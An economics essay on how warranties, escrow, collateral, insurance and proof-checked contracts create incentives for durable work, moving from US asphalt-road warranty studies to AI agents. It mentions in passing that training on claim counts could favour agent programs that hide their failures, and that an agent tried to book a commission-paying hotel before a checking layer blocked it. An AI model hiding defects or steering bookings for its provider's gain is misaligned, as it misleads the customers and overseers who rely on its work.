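A warranty gives a seller a reason to prevent failures, but only those that would appear before it ends. For example, if a seller's work fails 20 per cent of the time and each repair costs 1,000, the seller expects to pay 200 a job under a full warranty. Better materials that cost 100 a job would cut the failure rate to 5 per cent and the expected repair bill to 50. The seller buys them because they save 150 a job. If half of the failures appear after the warranty ends, the materials save the seller only 75 a job, and the seller does without them.

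Now suppose that sellers cannot change their failure rates. One seller's work fails 5 per cent of the time and another's 20 per cent, and buyers can't tell them apart. If work with a warranty sells for 100 more, the better seller gains 50 a job by offering one and the worse seller loses 100. Only the better seller offers it, so buyers can recognise good work although nobody's work has improved. If it sold for 250 more, both sellers would offer one and buyers could no longer tell them apart. A compulsory warranty like the French one also stops buyers from telling sellers apart this way, but it still gives sellers who can reduce their failures a reason to do so.

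### Roads with and without warranties

Road paving is a good test, because American states have built similar roads with and without warranties and measured both for years afterwards.

Indiana laid its first asphalt road under a five-year warranty in 1996. *Performance of Warranted Asphalt Pavements* (Sadeghi, McDaniel and Haddock, 2016) compared five such roads with ordinary ones of the same age, type, traffic level and structure. The roads with warranties lasted one to seven years longer. They were 12 to 17 years old by then, so the contractors had not simply built them to survive until the warranty ran out. A wider comparison in the same study projected 10 to 14 extra years, but that figure relies on extrapolating trends in roughness and rutting.

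Wisconsin's results depend on what lay under the asphalt. *Pavement Warranty Program in Wisconsin* (Battaglia, 2009) found that after 12 years, asphalt on a flexible base had a median distress score of 18 with a warranty and 43 without, where a higher score means more damage. For asphalt laid over old concrete, the warranty made no clear difference. Few of those roads had warranties, so the comparison is weaker. But cracks in old concrete also tend to spread up through new asphalt however carefully a contractor lays it, and an incentive can't do much about a fault the contractor doesn't control.

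Goldbaum (2012), in *Cost-Benefit Evaluation of Short-Term Warranties for Hot Mix Asphalt Pavements*, compared ten pairs of Colorado roads, one under warranty and one without, about ten years after construction. The roads with three- and five-year warranties were about 14 per cent rougher and had slightly deeper ruts, and Goldbaum found no tangible gain in lifespan. In several pairs, though, crews had milled away more of the old surface on the ordinary road before repaving it, which may have given that road an advantage. The U.S. Department of Transportation reported that Michigan, one of the heaviest users of warranties, had also not seen longer-lasting roads, although its contractors had become more innovative.

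How contractors responded to the warranties may explain some of this. Sadeghi and colleagues report that, for roads under warranty, one Ohio contractor calibrated its asphalt plant more often, wrote a manual for its paving crews, measured compaction in every layer, and paved the full width of the road at once to avoid a joint down the middle. Colorado's contractors, by contrast, said after their projects that they would do very little differently. We should not expect the warranty to have changed Colorado's roads if contractors built them the same way as before.

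Selection could explain part of the good results. Some states use warranties only on simple jobs, and Oregon uses them only on roads that are already structurally sound. Better contractors may also be more willing to bid for work with a warranty, as the signalling argument predicts. A state would still benefit from attracting these contractors, but it could not expect the same improvement if it required warranties from every contractor.

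The states also disagree on the cost. Ohio reported paying 8 or 9 per cent more for asphalt with a warranty. In Wisconsin, asphalt with a warranty cost about 17 per cent less than asphalt without one between 2006 and 2008. A contractor is unlikely to charge less for taking on more risk, so the Wisconsin jobs with warranties probably differed from the others in some other way, or the contractors saved money by choosing their own methods.

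In Colorado, roads with warranties cost $12,635 more per lane-mile to build and monitor, but $5,616 less a year to maintain. The state paid for no maintenance during the warranty period, so contractors may have paid for some of it instead. Maintenance costs on these roads were also rising faster, and Goldbaum suggests that a lack of early preventive work may be the reason. A contractor whose warranty ends in year three, and who has to repair only the defects that pass a set threshold by that deadline, has little reason to seal a small crack that will matter in year eight.

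Longer warranties would postpone that deadline, but contractors are less willing to accept them. In an Alabama survey, fewer contractors were willing to bid when the warranty lasted more than five years than when it lasted one to three. Indiana's programme declined in the mid-2000s, reportedly in part because the state tried to extend its warranties to ten years.

### Misuse, disputes and sellers that vanish

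A buyer with a full warranty has less reason to look after what they bought. In a 1985 model by Russell Cooper and Thomas Ross, both the seller's workmanship and the buyer's care affect whether a product fails, and neither side can observe what the other does. The best warranty in the model usually covers only part of the loss.

For example, suppose a failure costs 1,000. Careful work costs the seller 60, careful use costs the buyer 20, and each makes failure 10 percentage points less likely, which prevents an expected loss of 100. The seller takes care only if the warranty covers at least 60 per cent of the loss, and the buyer only if it covers no more than 80 per cent, so both take care if it covers 70 per cent. But if careful use cost the buyer 50, the buyer would take care only if the warranty covered no more than 50 per cent, and no single percentage would lead both to take care.

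Another way to deal with misuse is to measure how the buyer uses the product. Most road warranties end early if traffic exceeds the level the road was designed for, typically by 20 to 50 per cent. That requires reliable traffic counts, and Colorado installed scales in the road to get them.

The two sides may also disagree about why something failed. Ruts can come from poor asphalt, overloaded lorries or a weak layer underneath that the state designed. Sadeghi and colleagues recommend appointing a panel to settle such disputes when the project starts, before either side knows which explanation would favour it. Contractors also report keeping more records on jobs with warranties, in case they need them as evidence.

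A warranty doesn't protect the buyer if the seller has gone out of business by the time a defect appears. Bonds and retained payments do, but both have drawbacks. California holds back 10 per cent of the price on some road contracts and releases it in stages if the road performs well. Contractors in Texas worried that a similar arrangement would leave them short of cash. Surety companies, which issue the bonds, prefer warranties of two or three years because they find it hard to judge whether a contractor will still be solvent after that.

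Florida's standard contract includes a three-year warranty but no warranty bond. A contractor that refuses to make a repair can lose the right to bid for other state work for six months, or until it makes or pays for the repair. This approach is cheap and has apparently worked well, but it deters only companies that want more state work.

### How a provider's promise could reach the model

An AI agent can't give a warranty of its own. Ye and Tan (2026) point out in *Agent Contracts* that developers typically create an agent for one task and then discard it, which leaves nobody to sanction when it breaks an agreement. They propose limiting the agent's time, money and computing, and having separate software stop it when it reaches a limit. This would have helped a team whose agents got stuck in a conversation with each other for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. But such limits don't help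 when a program fails months after the agent that wrote it is gone, so a warranty against that has to bind the provider.

Suppose the payroll program that broke when the tax year changed came from a provider that sells many like it and promises to repair any that fail within a year. For the warranty to improve the agent's work, several things have to happen:

1. Customers notice the failures and claim.
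2. Someone establishes that the agent's work was at fault, and not a change the customer made later.
3. The provider pays, and the total is large enough for its managers to care.
4. Its engineers work out what the failed programs have in common, such as tax rates written directly into the code.
5. They add a test that runs each program with next year's date, and use it to check finished work or to score the agent in training.
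6. The agent's programs then survive the change of tax year for real customers as well as in the test.

A warranty may not give a provider enough reason to prevent failures if few customers claim. Suppose the provider sells 1,000 programs a year, 20 per cent fail, and each repair costs $1,000. If every customer with a failed program claims, the provider pays $200,000. New tests that cost $50,000 and cut failures to 5 per cent would save $150,000 in repairs. If only a quarter of those customers claim, the tests save $37,500, and the provider is better off paying for the repairs.

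A warranty can also fail to improve the model when the provider rents it from a developer. The provider can test the finished programs and send the bad ones back to the agent, but it usually can't retrain the model. It could ask the developer for a warranty in turn, but the two companies might then argue over whether the fault lay in the model or in the instructions and tools the provider had added.

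The provider may instead find a cheaper way to reduce claims than improving the work, such as excluding changes in tax law from the warranty or making customers fill in a long form. If the provider scored its agent on the number of claims, training could favour programs that hide their failures, as it could with reported defects. The provider can mostly avoid this by using claims only to design better tests.

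Refunds can also reward a provider for using a worse model. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) considers a customer who pays only for success and leaves after the first one. The provider earns the same single payment whichever model it uses, and a cheaper model may reach that success at a lower total cost even if it fails more often. In benchmark results the paper cites, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 per cent, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much to run. A first success would therefore cost the provider about 2.8 times as much with Opus as with Sonnet, while a customer served by Sonnet would see only slightly more failures on average.

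Paying a provider only if every task succeeds doesn't stop it from secretly substituting a cheaper model. If the customer leaves after the first failure, the provider gets nothing whichever model it used, so it may as well use the cheaper one. Velasevic and colleagues instead tie the payment to a running statistical comparison of how well each model would explain the results so far. This gives the provider a reason to use the better model no matter when the customer leaves, but it doesn't deal with defects that no result has yet revealed.

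### Escrow, collateral and underwriting

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of payment rules for AI agents. For a job such as writing a report, a third party holds the customer's fee in escrow. An evaluator checks the finished work against the agreement, and the fee then goes to the provider or back to the customer.

Escrow is not enough when the agent needs the customer's money to do the job. In one example, a customer wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. An underwriter, which acts as an insurer, charges the customer a $0.20 premium and requires the provider to deposit $1 as collateral. If the agent loses the $10, the provider forfeits its $1 and the underwriter pays the other $9.

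Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs of this second kind, in which the agent lost the money 15 per cent of the time on average. When the premium equalled the expected claims, customers bought cover for 45 per cent of the jobs and their total losses fell by 61 per cent, but the underwriter became insolvent. At twice that premium, customers bought cover for only 13 per cent of the jobs, and their losses fell by 24 per cent.

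Hua and colleagues conclude from the insolvency that an underwriter has to charge more than its expected claims. That is true of any insurer with costs and a need for reserves, but the simulation is weak evidence for it. An underwriter whose premium equals its expected claims breaks even on average, so it will finish some runs slightly in debt by chance.

The fall in losses also depends on the assumption that the underwriter always pays, even after it runs out of money. In the most extreme case, the underwriter recognised no risk and gave cover away. Customers seemed very well protected, but the underwriter finished more than 67,000 in debt, so in reality its promise to many of them would have been worthless.

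The simulation cannot show whether the scheme improves agents' work, because each provider's failure rate is fixed. Requiring collateral prevented 12 to 23 per cent of failures, but only because some risky jobs never went ahead. This resembles a warranty's signalling effect more than its incentive effect. Hua and colleagues also make clear that the numbers are invented.

The timing of the evaluator's decision matters most for durability. If the evaluator approves the payroll program in January and releases the fee, the customer has no escrow left to claim when the program fails in April. The standard lets the parties set their own periods for claims and disputes, so they could keep part of the fee in escrow until the new tax year. As with a builder's retained payment, the provider would have to wait for that money.

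### What providers and insurers promise now

According to Hua and colleagues, the user of an AI agent today usually pays in advance and bears the loss if the agent fails. Under their standard terms, AI companies commonly supply the service "as is", without promising that its output will be correct, and cap their liability. Some make firmer promises about other risks. In 2023, Microsoft undertook to defend business customers of its Copilot assistants against copyright claims over the assistants' output. That promise does not cover a customer's loss when a payroll program stops working.

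Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that fall short of an agreed level of performance. But in January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

Insurance makes a provider's promise more credible, but it can weaken the provider's incentive to improve its agent if the premium stays the same however often the agent fails. An insurer that tests the agent and charges according to the results would restore some of that incentive, though the provider could then train the agent to do well on the insurer's tests.

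AI agents are also awkward to insure because copies of a model share its faults. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 programs, each with a 5 per cent chance of a $1,000 failure. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay $50,000 and will rarely pay more than $70,000. If they all depend on one fault that has a 5 per cent chance of being present, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer pays either nothing or $1 million. Hua and colleagues' simulation treats failures as independent, so it probably understates the reserves a real underwriter would need.

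### Proof before payment

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes preventing breaches rather than compensating for them. The agent works inside a controlled program called the Airlock. Before each action, such as a payment, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof is wrong, so the customer does not need to trust the agent or know why it acted.

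In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels that an agreed AI model rates at least 7 out of 10. When it tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, the Airlock refuses because the agent can't prove that the hotel qualifies. The agency's €300 fee sits in escrow, so the family can't withhold it and the agency can't claim it early. The Airlock releases the fee once the agent proves it has made the bookings and obtained the visa, and refunds it if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

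A proof is useful for durability because it can cover cases that have not happened yet. A contract for a payroll program could require correct results for every date in the next ten years, and a valid proof would show on the day of delivery that the program meets that requirement. But the proof would cover only what the parties had thought to write down. Even if it showed that the program applies whatever tax rates it receives, the program might still fail if the government introduced a new kind of tax.

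Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a contract can fail to capture what the user wants. A travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel, but not matching dates, would let the agent collect its fee for a useless trip. The AI model that rates the hotels is another weak point, since a hotel could write its description to get a higher rating. They have proved that the method enforces the contract under stated assumptions, but have not yet measured whether agents can find the proofs at a reasonable cost. They suggest deposits or insurance for the remaining failures and leave the design of both to later work.
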